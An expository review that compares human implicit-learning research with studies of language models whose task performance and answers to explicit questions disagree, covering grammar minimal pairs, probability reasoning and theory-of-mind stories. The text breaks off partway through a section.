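# When AI Models Succeed at a Task but Fail Explicit Tests of the Same Knowledge

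## What the dissociation is and how psychologists interpret it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can do a task well but fail a direct question about the knowledge the task seems to require. It can also state a rule correctly and then not follow it. Psychologists found the same gap in people long before language models existed, and they disagreed about what it meant. Much of their argument also applies to models, because it concerns how to compare two tests.

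In a story from child psychology, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, somebody moves it to a green one. Where will Maxi look? The right answer is the blue cupboard, since he did not see the move. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in answering questions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write that such a model may be unable to reply in the format this kind of test requires, but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the story's possible endings.

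### How a language model arrives at an answer

Both results in Maxi's case come out of the same calculation. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and it recomputes that list at every one of its layers, each time mixing in information from the earlier tokens. From the last hidden state it derives a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

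P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

A program then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

A researcher can therefore compare "blue" with "green" as the ending of a sentence about Maxi without asking the model anything. If "blue" has a probability of 0.03 and "green" 0.01, the model rates the correct ending, "blue", as three times more likely than "green". But if the researcher asks the model a question, it may answer with neither word, because some third word is more probable than both.

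Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it computes hidden states. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, for instance by adding instructions or a few solved examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. If a better prompt brings out an ability, the model had probably already learned most of it, whereas an ability that appears after fine-tuning may have come from the fine-tuning.

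Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states instead of its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a hidden state *h*, usually through a weighted sum, *w·h + b*. For Maxi's story, a probe might recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task by itself, and that a model may not use the information a probe can extract. To test whether the model uses it, researchers alter the hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly.

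### The two directions of the gap

Task performance is how well a model does what its developers trained it to do or what a user asks for, such as predicting the next word or giving a route. An explicit test is a direct question about the knowledge the task seems to need, such as a rule, belief or definition. A perturbation test repeats a problem the model has solved, with a small change that someone who understood the problem should be able to handle. For example, a researcher might make the cupboard doors in Maxi's story transparent. A dissociation is a result in which two measures meant to reflect the same knowledge disagree, or respond differently to the same treatment.

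| | Passes the explicit test | Fails the explicit test |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the task well** | The measures agree | Does but cannot state: a base model gives the right ending of a story the higher probability, but cannot answer the question about it |
| **Does the task badly** | States but does not use: a model defines an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then fails to apply it | The measures agree |

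Van Duijn and colleagues also report the rhyme-scheme failure and connect it with a wider "knowing-doing gap" between what models say and what they do when they act as agents. Perturbation tests can expose a gap without asking the model about rules. For example, a model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, yet its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours.

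### People who could run a factory but not explain it

The human precedent comes from a computer game about a sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and sees how much sugar the factory produces, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. The aim is to hold production at a target, usually 9,000 tons. The player does not know the rule behind the game:

P_t = 2 × W_t − P_(t−1)

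Here *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is the output in thousands of tons, and the program keeps *P* between 1 and 12. If the factory has just produced 5,000 tons and the player hires 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two thirds of the turns, the program also randomly raises or lowers the result by 1,000 tons. After the game, the player fills in a questionnaire. In a typical item, a factory has 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and the player has to predict its next output if it employs 900 workers.

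Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments with systems of this type. Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system and had no effect on their ability to answer questions about it. Verbal instruction did the opposite: it improved the answers and left control where it was. Speaking aloud during the game changed neither. Instruction and speaking aloud together, however, did improve control. (Later work muddied the finding on speech. *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance* (1989) gives evidence that speaking aloud may help, and suggests that earlier studies missed the benefit because a graph of the system's behaviour on the screen was already doing the same job.)

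In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, people who were better at controlling the system also tended to give worse answers to questions about it. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people have two antagonistic ways of learning. In their view, explicit learning is selective and people can report what they learned, while implicit learning passively picks up regularities and can interfere with explicit learning.

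Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offered a much simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. They represented the factory as a table with 12 rows for the current output and 12 columns for the workforce, where each of the 144 cells gives the next output. To answer a questionnaire item, a player has to give the content of one cell. A player who soon reaches 9,000 tons and stays near it visits the same few cells repeatedly, while a player who keeps missing the target sees more of the table. Good controllers may therefore give poor answers simply because they have seen fewer of the transitions that the questions cover.

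To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students play two blocks of 30 turns and then answer 12 questions. In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group kept the same target throughout and another received a new target in each of three blocks. The table gives the correlations among the number of different transitions each student saw, the number of turns on target in the final block, and the number of correct answers.

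| Players | Transitions seen and control | Transitions seen and answers | Control and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all 38 (second block) | −0.40 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| First experiment, 28 intermediate learners | −0.67 | 0.64 | −0.73 |
| Second experiment, same target | −0.47 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| Second experiment, changing target | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

For players with a single target, the results in the first two columns match the prediction, and so do the answers to individual questions. In the first experiment, players correctly answered 44 of 79 questions (56%) about transitions they had encountered during the game, and 146 of 377 (39%) about transitions they had not.

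Other evidence for the account is weaker. The negative correlation between control scores and answer scores, which the account set out to explain, was not statistically significant in either full sample. Berry and Broadbent's evidence for it was also uneven. Nine of their ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.31, but only one was significant by itself. The strong correlation of −0.73 comes from a statistical procedure that split the first sample by the same two scores, so part of it may come from the split. The number of transitions is better evidence because the procedure did not use it, and it fits the account. The remaining ten students had learned either almost nothing or nearly everything, and among them control scores and answer scores rose together (0.61).

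Players with changing targets saw more transitions (39.5 on average, against 31.1) but, contrary to the prediction, answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 of 24, against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues suggest that these players saw too many transitions to memorise any well. The researchers limit their claim to the negative correlations, which leaves the separate effects of practice and instruction unexplained.

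A simulation in the same paper raises a different possibility, that players could do respectably with a rule of thumb that does not appear in the questionnaire. Five players had said that about 900 workers seemed right for about 9,000 tons. The researchers simulated 5,000 players who employed 900 workers on every turn, regardless of output. The simulated players hit the target on an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, compared with 7.6 for the real students in their first block and about 9 in their second.

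People's goals also affect whether they can describe what they have learned. In a doctoral thesis, *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, Geddes (1997) used a related game in which the player exchanges moods with a computer "person" on a 12-step scale from very rude to loving. Earlier researchers had inferred implicit learning whenever players controlled the person better than chance but could neither predict its next mood nor describe the rule. Geddes told some players to look for the pattern instead of aiming for a particular mood, and they could then describe the rule perfectly. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that the new goal worked by changing the range of interactions players saw, so exposure of the kind that Buchner and colleagues measured cannot be the full explanation here. Geddes also separated prediction questions about sequences a player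 had met from questions about new ones. Success only on familiar sequences suggests memory, because predicting new ones requires the rule.

### Two conditions for a convincing dissociation

The sugar factory is one instance of a general problem that Shanks and St. John (1994) described in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, a review of claims that people learn things without being aware of them. They held any such claim to two criteria. The information criterion requires an explicit test to measure the same information that people actually use in the task. The sensitivity criterion requires an explicit test to detect that knowledge as well as the task does.

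Their worked example is an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues from 1987. A target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and people pressed a button to show which one. The trials came in runs of seven, and the target's place on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its place on trial 7. Over thousands of runs people responded faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. They had therefore learned something specific about the sequence, but none of them could report a rule.

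Under the information criterion, this dissociation may reflect only a difference between what people learned and what the experimenters tested. To count as aware, a person had to name a full set of four positions together with the resulting seventh. But the target's position on trial 6 alone helped predict its position on trial 7. With the four quarters labelled A, B, C and D, a target in A on trial 6 was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who had learned this would respond faster and could perhaps have reported it, but would have received no credit for awareness.

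It also fails the sensitivity criterion. During the reaction-time task, the screen, the keyboard and the rapid pace reminded people of what they had learned, but they had none of these reminders when asked for a verbal report. In a 1978 memory study by Nelson, recognition tests detected items that people had failed to recall freely, while free recall detected nothing that recognition had missed. A person may therefore have a single body of knowledge and show more of it on the easier test.

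Experiments on artificial grammars show that people can sometimes report what they learned when researchers ask about the right information. In 1967 Reber had people memorise letter strings that followed a hidden set of rules. They then classified 79% of new strings correctly but could not state the rules. Shanks and St. John point to later work by Perruchet and Pacteau, who asked about pairs of letters instead. People recognised the pairs well, and their judgements of whole strings depended largely on what they had learned about pairs. They were much better at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair than strings that put legal pairs in an illegal order.

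Reber and colleagues objected to the more sensitive tests because implicit knowledge may influence answers on a recognition test, so a correct choice no longer proves that the person has conscious access to that knowledge. The objection is strong, and a similar one applies to language models. Making an explicit test more like the original task makes it more sensitive, but also makes it harder to distinguish from that task. Shanks and St. John reply that without such tests, nobody could distinguish a lack of knowledge from an insensitive test. They accept that people often perform better than they can explain, but dispute that a separate, unconscious learning system must be responsible.

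For AI models, a question about the street map may fail the information criterion if the model predicts taxi turns from local traffic patterns. A false-belief question fails the sensitivity criterion if it requires an answer format that a base model cannot produce.

### What a gap can establish

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail the question about Maxi because she does not understand its wording. A model may fail because of the prompt's format, how the text splits into tokens, or limits on what it may output. In this older sense, "performance" includes both the explicit test and the task, and neither shows competence directly. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against both reading human-like abilities into fluent output and dismissing an ability because it does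 not appear in a human way.

A single dissociation is weak evidence for two kinds of knowledge, because a difference in difficulty can produce the same result. Suppose that knowledge is one quantity, *k*, and that success requires a *k* above 3 on the task and above 7 on the explicit test. Anyone with a *k* of 5 would then succeed at the task and fail the test.

A double dissociation, in which one treatment improves only task performance and another improves only explicit test performance, is harder to explain away. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern in people who start from the same point, because each treatment would have to raise *k*, and the one that raised it more would have to improve both measures.

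Berry and Broadbent's findings on practice and instruction have this form. They count against a single scale of knowledge, provided the two "no effect" results don't hide effects too small for the experiments to detect. They do not prove that there are two learning systems, because instruction may have supplied facts that help more with answering a questionnaire than with controlling a factory, which would again raise the problem of the information criterion. But instruction did improve control when people also spoke aloud, so the facts seem to have been usable, and people who received only instruction may have known them without applying them.

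An even stronger pattern is a single treatment that has opposite effects on performance in two tasks. Shanks and St. John knew of only one study that came close, by Hayes and Broadbent in 1988, which used two versions of the computer-person game. In one, the person's mood depended on the player's current move, and players could report the rule accurately. In the other, it depended on the previous move, and their reports were very poor. Partway through, the experimenters changed the rule. The change hurt performance more in the previous-move version for players with no other task, but more in the current-move version for players who also had to generate random letters or digits. This suggested two systems, only one of which relied on working memory. Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that the change affected both versions about equally, with or without the extra task.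 They suspected that the original result came from including people who had learned very little before the rule changed.

### Four explanations of a gap

When a model succeeds at a task but fails an explicit test of the same knowledge, at least four explanations are possible, and more than one can be true of the same result.

The model may lack the knowledge and do the task some other way, as the simulated factory managers did by keeping a constant 900 workers. If so, performance should fall when the task is changed so that the other method no longer works. The taxi model's collapse on detours fits this well.

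Alternatively, the model may have the knowledge, but the question fails to bring it out. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The models reverse the facts easily when both are in the prompt, so the problem is how training stored the fact in the weights. If this explanation is right, elicitation should help. Elicitation is any change of prompt, examples or light training meant to bring out an ability that ordinary questioning does not show. Light training is the least conclusive form because it may add the knowledge it seems to uncover.

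The test may also add demands of its own. To answer a question about a rule, a model has to interpret the question, find the relevant content and put it into the required form, and it can fail at any of these steps. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people's verbal reports are evidence, but that a researcher who relies on them has to explain the mechanism that generates them and how instructions and tasks affect it. If these demands cause the gap, it should shrink when researchers simplify the test's format and keep its content the same.

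Finally, the model may have a biased way of answering. A model that always replies "yes" when asked whether a sentence is grammatical will score 50% on a test of 50 grammatical and 50 ungrammatical sentences, the same as guessing. But its raw score for "yes" may still be higher for nearly every grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical ones. In that case, the model separates the two kinds well, but its threshold for answering "yes" is too low. Researchers can distinguish this model from an ignorant one by comparing the raw scores, but not by counting correct answers.

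## Comparing a model's word predictions with its answers to questions

Researchers can use a minimal pair to test a language model's grammar in two ways. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In a direct measurement, researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. In a metalinguistic prompt, they ask the model a question about the sentences.

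### One pair, two measures

To avoid multiplying many small numbers, researchers add up the logarithms of the word probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Probability, "has" version | Log | Probability, "have" version | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| child | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| has / have | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| studied | 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
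| Total | | −19.34 | | −22.33 |

The grammatical sentence's log probability is higher by about 3.0, which makes it roughly 20 times as probable as the other (e^3.0 ≈ 20), so the model passes.

For the metalinguistic prompt, the researcher numbers the sentences 1 and 2, asks the model which is better English, and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. If, again with invented numbers, "1" gets 0.5 and "2" gets 0.3 whichever sentence comes first, the model is right when the grammatical sentence comes first and wrong when it comes second. Over both orders it scores 50%, the same as guessing, although its word probabilities clearly distinguish the two sentences.

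Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison across four tasks.

| Task | Direct measurement | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word comes next? | 384 simple sentences, 222 news items |
| Compare two words | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these words is more likely? | 395 pairs |
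| Judge one sentence | Probability of each sentence in a minimal pair | Is this a good English sentence? | 735 pairs |
| Compare two sentences | The same probabilities | Which sentence is better? | The same 735 pairs |

They worded each question in three ways, from a short question right before the sentence to a longer one that put more text between the sentence and the answer. The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. They could not test ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to those models' word probabilities.

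Direct measurement nearly always gave the best score, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5, for instance, predicted words best when the prompt was phrased as an instruction. Models that did better than chance also scored higher when the question included both sentences than when they had to judge one sentence alone.

Hu and Levy then checked whether the two measures agreed item by item. For most tasks, they correlated the model's margin between the right and wrong options under direct measurement with its margin under each prompt. The correlation weakened as the wording and the task became less like plain next-word prediction. The sentences stayed the same across wordings, so missing grammatical knowledge can't explain the effect of wording. The two measures differed even in the word-prediction task, where the question is about exactly what the model computes anyway.

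A small follow-up in Mandarin found the opposite. In GPT-3.5's sentence comparisons, direct measurement was right on 60% of pairs and the prompts were right on 80%. OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and Hu and Levy suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompt may have helped it.

### Why harder questions penalise small models more

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are separate from the ability it is supposed to measure, such as having to remember a long question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether these demands hurt the performance of weaker models more than stronger ones, as they seem to do for younger children compared with older ones.

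They tested 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. For word prediction and grammar, they compared direct measurement with a metalinguistic prompt. For two kinds of reasoning puzzle, they compared an answer the model wrote with a forced choice, in which they checked which of several given answers the model rated as most probable. The "demand gap" is the score on the less demanding test minus the score on the more demanding one. For the three tasks with right and wrong answers, they calculated it in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than a rise from 50% to 55%. In plain percentages, the gap could shrink simply because the score on the less demanding test was approaching its maximum.

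The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This effect was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and puzzles about patterns of digits, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). Two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, stayed close to chance on the grammar prompt at every size, so their gap barely changed. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. Its direct word predictions levelled off early, while its answers to the question "What word is most likely to come next?" kept improving for much longer.

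The effect was not significant for trick questions. In one of them, a chair costs $10 more than a coat, the two together cost $13, and the model has to work out the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Large models strongly favoured the intuitive answers. Small models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answers than to the intuitive ones, but much more to other, atypical answers. The forced choice compared only the correct and intuitive answers, so it counted the small models as correct. An easier test can therefore credit a model with knowledge it may not have.

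These results affect claims that an ability appears only in large models. Suppose a small and a large model would each get 90% of minimal pairs right on a direct test. The small one can handle the question format on 10% of items and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. The large one can handle the format on 90% of items and scores 86%. In this invented example, scores on the question-based test leap from near chance to good, although both models have the same grammatical knowledge. Hu and Frank conclude that the size at which an ability becomes visible depends partly on the test. Some such leaps may still reflect real differences in ability, but anyone who claims that small models lack an ability should also test them in a less demanding way.

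### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

These experiments were mostly in English and used models that are now several generations old. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages and six recent model families. Their test set, MultiBLiMP, contains 121,305 minimal pairs, all on agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. They tested each model's base version and its post-trained version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and match people's preferences.

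They define the inarticulate gap for a post-trained model as:

Gap = Accuracy(direct) − Accuracy(metalinguistic)

The metalinguistic prompt is a question in English about which of two numbered sentences is correct. The gap is only the difference between two scores, so it does not test whether models can introspect about their grammar. The table gives average accuracy over all languages in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the same gap for the base versions.

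| Largest model in family | Direct | Metalinguistic | Gap | Same difference, base version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 | 1.2 |

Base models show the gap too, so post-training cannot be its only cause. Languages with a larger gap in the base model tended to have a larger gap after post-training (correlation of 0.60). Chen and Jumelet infer that the difficulty arises during pretraining, the initial training on text. They treat the gap in base models as a baseline for the mismatch between the two test formats.

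The effect of model size on the gap varied with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In the seven languages with the most text, which include English, Russian and Spanish, the gap for post-trained Gemma 3 fell from 22.8 points in the 1B model to 3.8 in the 27B model. In the 36 languages with the least text, it changed little, from 3.5 to 4.7 points. Even the 27B model scored only 61.7% in those languages on the direct test, where guessing gives 50%, so the small gap reflects limited knowledge rather than a better ability to express it.

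Gemma 4's negative gap also needs careful interpretation. Post-training lowered the model's direct score by 9.5 points and its metalinguistic score by only 2.1, so the gap turned negative even though its answers to questions did not improve. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on sentences in a chat format, so some of the drop may come from the format rather than a loss of grammatical knowledge.

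Direct measurement can also miss knowledge. Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in the tested language, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", before each sentence, and the average score of the largest post-trained models rose from 78.3% to 80.6%. The languages with little text gained most, which fits the earlier result in Mandarin. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports larger effects in English. Grammatical sentences placed before the test pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, ungrammatical ones lowered it sharply, and unrelated text made almost no difference.

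### Correct answers about probability, wrong continuations

Models can do better at answering questions about probability than at predicting words in texts based on the same problems. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, turned multiple-choice questions about probability into texts for a model to complete. For example, a question might be about the probability that two fair dice add up to 7. The matching text describes two dice being cast and ends with "The sum of their faces is equal to". The researchers compare the model's probabilities for "2" to "12" with the true ones, or check whether it gives the highest probability to 7, the most likely total. They call success at completing the text implicit probabilistic reasoning, and success at answering the question explicit probabilistic reasoning.

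They ran about 1,300 scenarios on ten openly available models. In one scenario, Llama 3.3 70B received figures on hospital staff, 18% of whom work in surgical wards.

| Condition | Surgical wards | Other wards | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 16 = 14.56% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 0.18 × 13 + 0.82 × 10 = 10.54% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 0.18 × 7 + 0.82 × 5 = 5.36% |

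The model's input did not include the last column. Asked for the probability that Sam, a member of staff, has anxiety, the model gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. But when completing a sentence about the condition Sam most likely has, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. It then wrote out the calculation and got 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

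The two tests don't ask for quite the same thing. The question needs one weighted average, while the sentence needs three and a comparison between them. By the information criterion, part of the difference could come from this extra work. The coin and dice scenarios are simpler, and the same split appeared there. Mondal and colleagues identified several things that distort the completed text:

- **An earlier result.** For a single roll of a fair die, Llama 3.3 came close to giving each face one sixth. After a text that mentioned a previous roll, it strongly favoured or avoided the number that had already come up, although the rolls were independent.
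- **Partial information.** Every model was right when the clues left only one possible outcome, as with "even and smaller than 3" for one die. When several outcomes remained, models often rated an unlikely one highest.
- **Order and labels.** Told that options A and B were equally likely, the models gave A a probability of between 0.72 and 0.99. Mistral's 24B model favoured "Left" over "Right" whichever came first.

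One explanation for the dice results is that a language model predicts what people write, which can differ from how dice land. A person who has just written that a die landed on 3 may be reluctant to write 3 again, so an accurate prediction of human writing could give 3 a probability other than one sixth. This explanation does not apply to Sam's diagnosis, where the correct completion is the most likely condition and the model has the figures it needs to identify it. Mondal and colleagues also acknowledge that other wordings might produce better completions.

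### What a failed question shows

The grammar studies suggest that a model that fails a question may still have the knowledge being tested. In the seven highest-resource languages, post-trained Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 95.3% of pairs on average, so its 57.3% score on questions across all languages is no reason to think it never learned agreement. The questions fail the sensitivity criterion because they miss knowledge that the direct test detects. A tendency to answer "yes" can hide knowledge in the same way.

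The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees. According to Hu and Levy, he argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People can correct a slip if they have more time, but in his view extra time doesn't help a model, so its errors show what it lacks. Hu and Levy answer that a model's word probabilities may contain information that the model can't use to answer a question, and that giving it solved examples or having it write out its reasoning can correct some of these errors. Their answer is better on the narrow question of whether the model has learned the grammatical rule. Katzir's view is still a useful reminder that being unable to answer is a real limitation, especially for someone who can only use the model by asking it questions.

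The probability scenarios show that neither measure always gives the higher estimate of what a model knows. If the researchers had looked only at the completed texts, they would have missed that the models could answer the questions.

### Word frequency, length and meaning

The main objection to direct measurement is that a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. Each additional word lowers the total, and rare words lower it more than common ones. A widely used correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, removes both effects:

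SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here *p* is the log-probability of the sentence under the model, *u* is the log-probability it would get from word frequencies alone, and ℓ is the number of tokens. In an invented example, a six-token sentence of common words has *p* = −30 and *u* = −42, and a six-token sentence of rarer words has *p* = −45 and *u* = −57. Their log-probabilities under the model differ by 15, but both have a SLOR of 2.

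*What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) found that SLOR corrects too much. It replaced SLOR, which assumes that β is 1 and γ is 0, with (p − βu + γ) / ℓ, and estimated β and γ from people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences. The best β was below 1 for every model. It was lower for larger models because they predict rare words better from context and so need less correction for them. The new score's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's.

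Minimal pairs deal with much of the problem without a formula, since the two sentences have nearly the same words and length. They also control for meaning, which neither correction does. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's famous example, is grammatical but improbable because hardly anyone would want to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the joint result of what a writer wants to say and whether the writer makes an error in saying it. If *m* is the intended message and ε is the small probability of an error, then approximately:

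log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(m) + log ε + log A

*A* reflects how many different errors are possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are, and the researchers treat it as constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and not on how probable the message is.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to two sentences tests its knowledge of grammar only if both sentences express the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model may give the second a higher probability because "he" is so much more common than "Cordelia". Hu and colleagues studied about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs and found, as expected, that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and that this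 link was generally weaker when their meanings were further apart.

Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. They argue that if probability reveals grammar, some threshold should separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. No such threshold appears. When Hu and colleagues pooled English sentences from different pairs, the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even with SLOR. Within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts this overlap in scores, because the pooled sentences carry very different messages. Their reply defends minimal pairs as a test of whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical rule. It does not show that the model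 can judge a single sentence as people do, and the simple scores they tried do not provide such a judgement.

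## Testing whether models use what they can state

Researchers test for the reverse gap, in which a model states something correctly but does not use it. They ask the model for a fact or definition, then give it a problem that requires that knowledge. A model that answers the first question correctly can evidently handle questions, so a confusing format is less likely to explain a failure on the problem than it was in the grammar studies. It is harder to make sure that the problem requires nothing beyond what the model has stated.

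### What Mary knows and what she will do

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Clinical psychologists distinguish between recognising a person's belief and using it to predict what the person will do, because some patients can do the first but struggle with the second. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for the same split, using 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack a piece of information. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, with two possible answers each.

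| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? | No |
| Behaviour | Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay |
| Judgement | Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? | Yes |

Mary cannot see inside the can, and all three answers depend on this. The stories avoid words such as "notices" and "believes", so a model has to infer from the situation what a character doesn't know. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators accepted in every respect.

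They tested 21 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from August 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
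| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B recognised the character's ignorance in nearly every story, but it called the character's action reasonable in only 10% of them. That score is too far below 50% to come from guessing, and the model seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a neighbour who sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When prompted to reason step by step, it wrote that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, without considering that the neighbour could not see the snake. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were fairly accurate on all three types of question.

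Part of the gap may arise because the right answer to the explicit mental-state question is always "no", since every story is about somebody who does not know something. Gu and colleagues had a good reason to choose such stories. If Mary knew about the mould, a model could predict her behaviour from the facts alone, without considering her beliefs. But a model that tends to answer "no" will also get a high score. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on mental states, while the 3B version scored 62.1% and the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.1%. The smallest model's higher score is unlikely to reflect better understanding, especially as it got only 22.1% of the behaviour questions right. Matched stories in which the character does know, say because the can is transparent, would show how much this tendency raises the scores.

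A model may get the behaviour question wrong because it has learned how stories usually go. Writers seldom mention mouldy chips for no reason, so the model may predict that somebody will discover the mould. This cannot explain the scores on the judgement question, in which Mary has already paid. Those scores were mostly even lower, and they stayed below 30% when Gu and colleagues reworded the question and retested three of the large models.

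The results also varied widely by type of story. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they identified mental states. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more careful with such topics. Whatever the reason, a model that could not use beliefs at all should not do well in one setting and badly in another.

### How much of the gap help can close

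Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether such failures disappear when a model gets help. They call questions about a mental state explicit, and questions that require a model to use that mental state applied. The explicit-to-applied gap is the difference between the two scores:

Gap = Accuracy(explicit) − Accuracy(applied)

On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Its applied score, the average of the last two, is about 27.5%, which is 71.9 percentage points below its mental-state score. This gap was 63.6 points for GPT-oss 20B and 21.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's average over all three question types was 51.5%, which would look like guessing if reported alone.

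The size of the gap depends on how researchers score the answers. Gu and colleagues had the 8B Llama model write its answers, and it scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three types of question. The gap between the first score and the average of the other two is about 42 points. Saxena and colleagues instead compared the total log-probabilities of the two possible answers, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage, as it does with sentences. This may account for some of the difference between the gaps in the two studies.

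Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. Under the capacity-limitation hypothesis, a model lacks some of the reasoning it needs to get from a belief to a prediction. Under the latent-competence hypothesis, it has the relevant social knowledge but does not apply it consistently in ordinary use. To compare them, the researchers gave the models several kinds of help:

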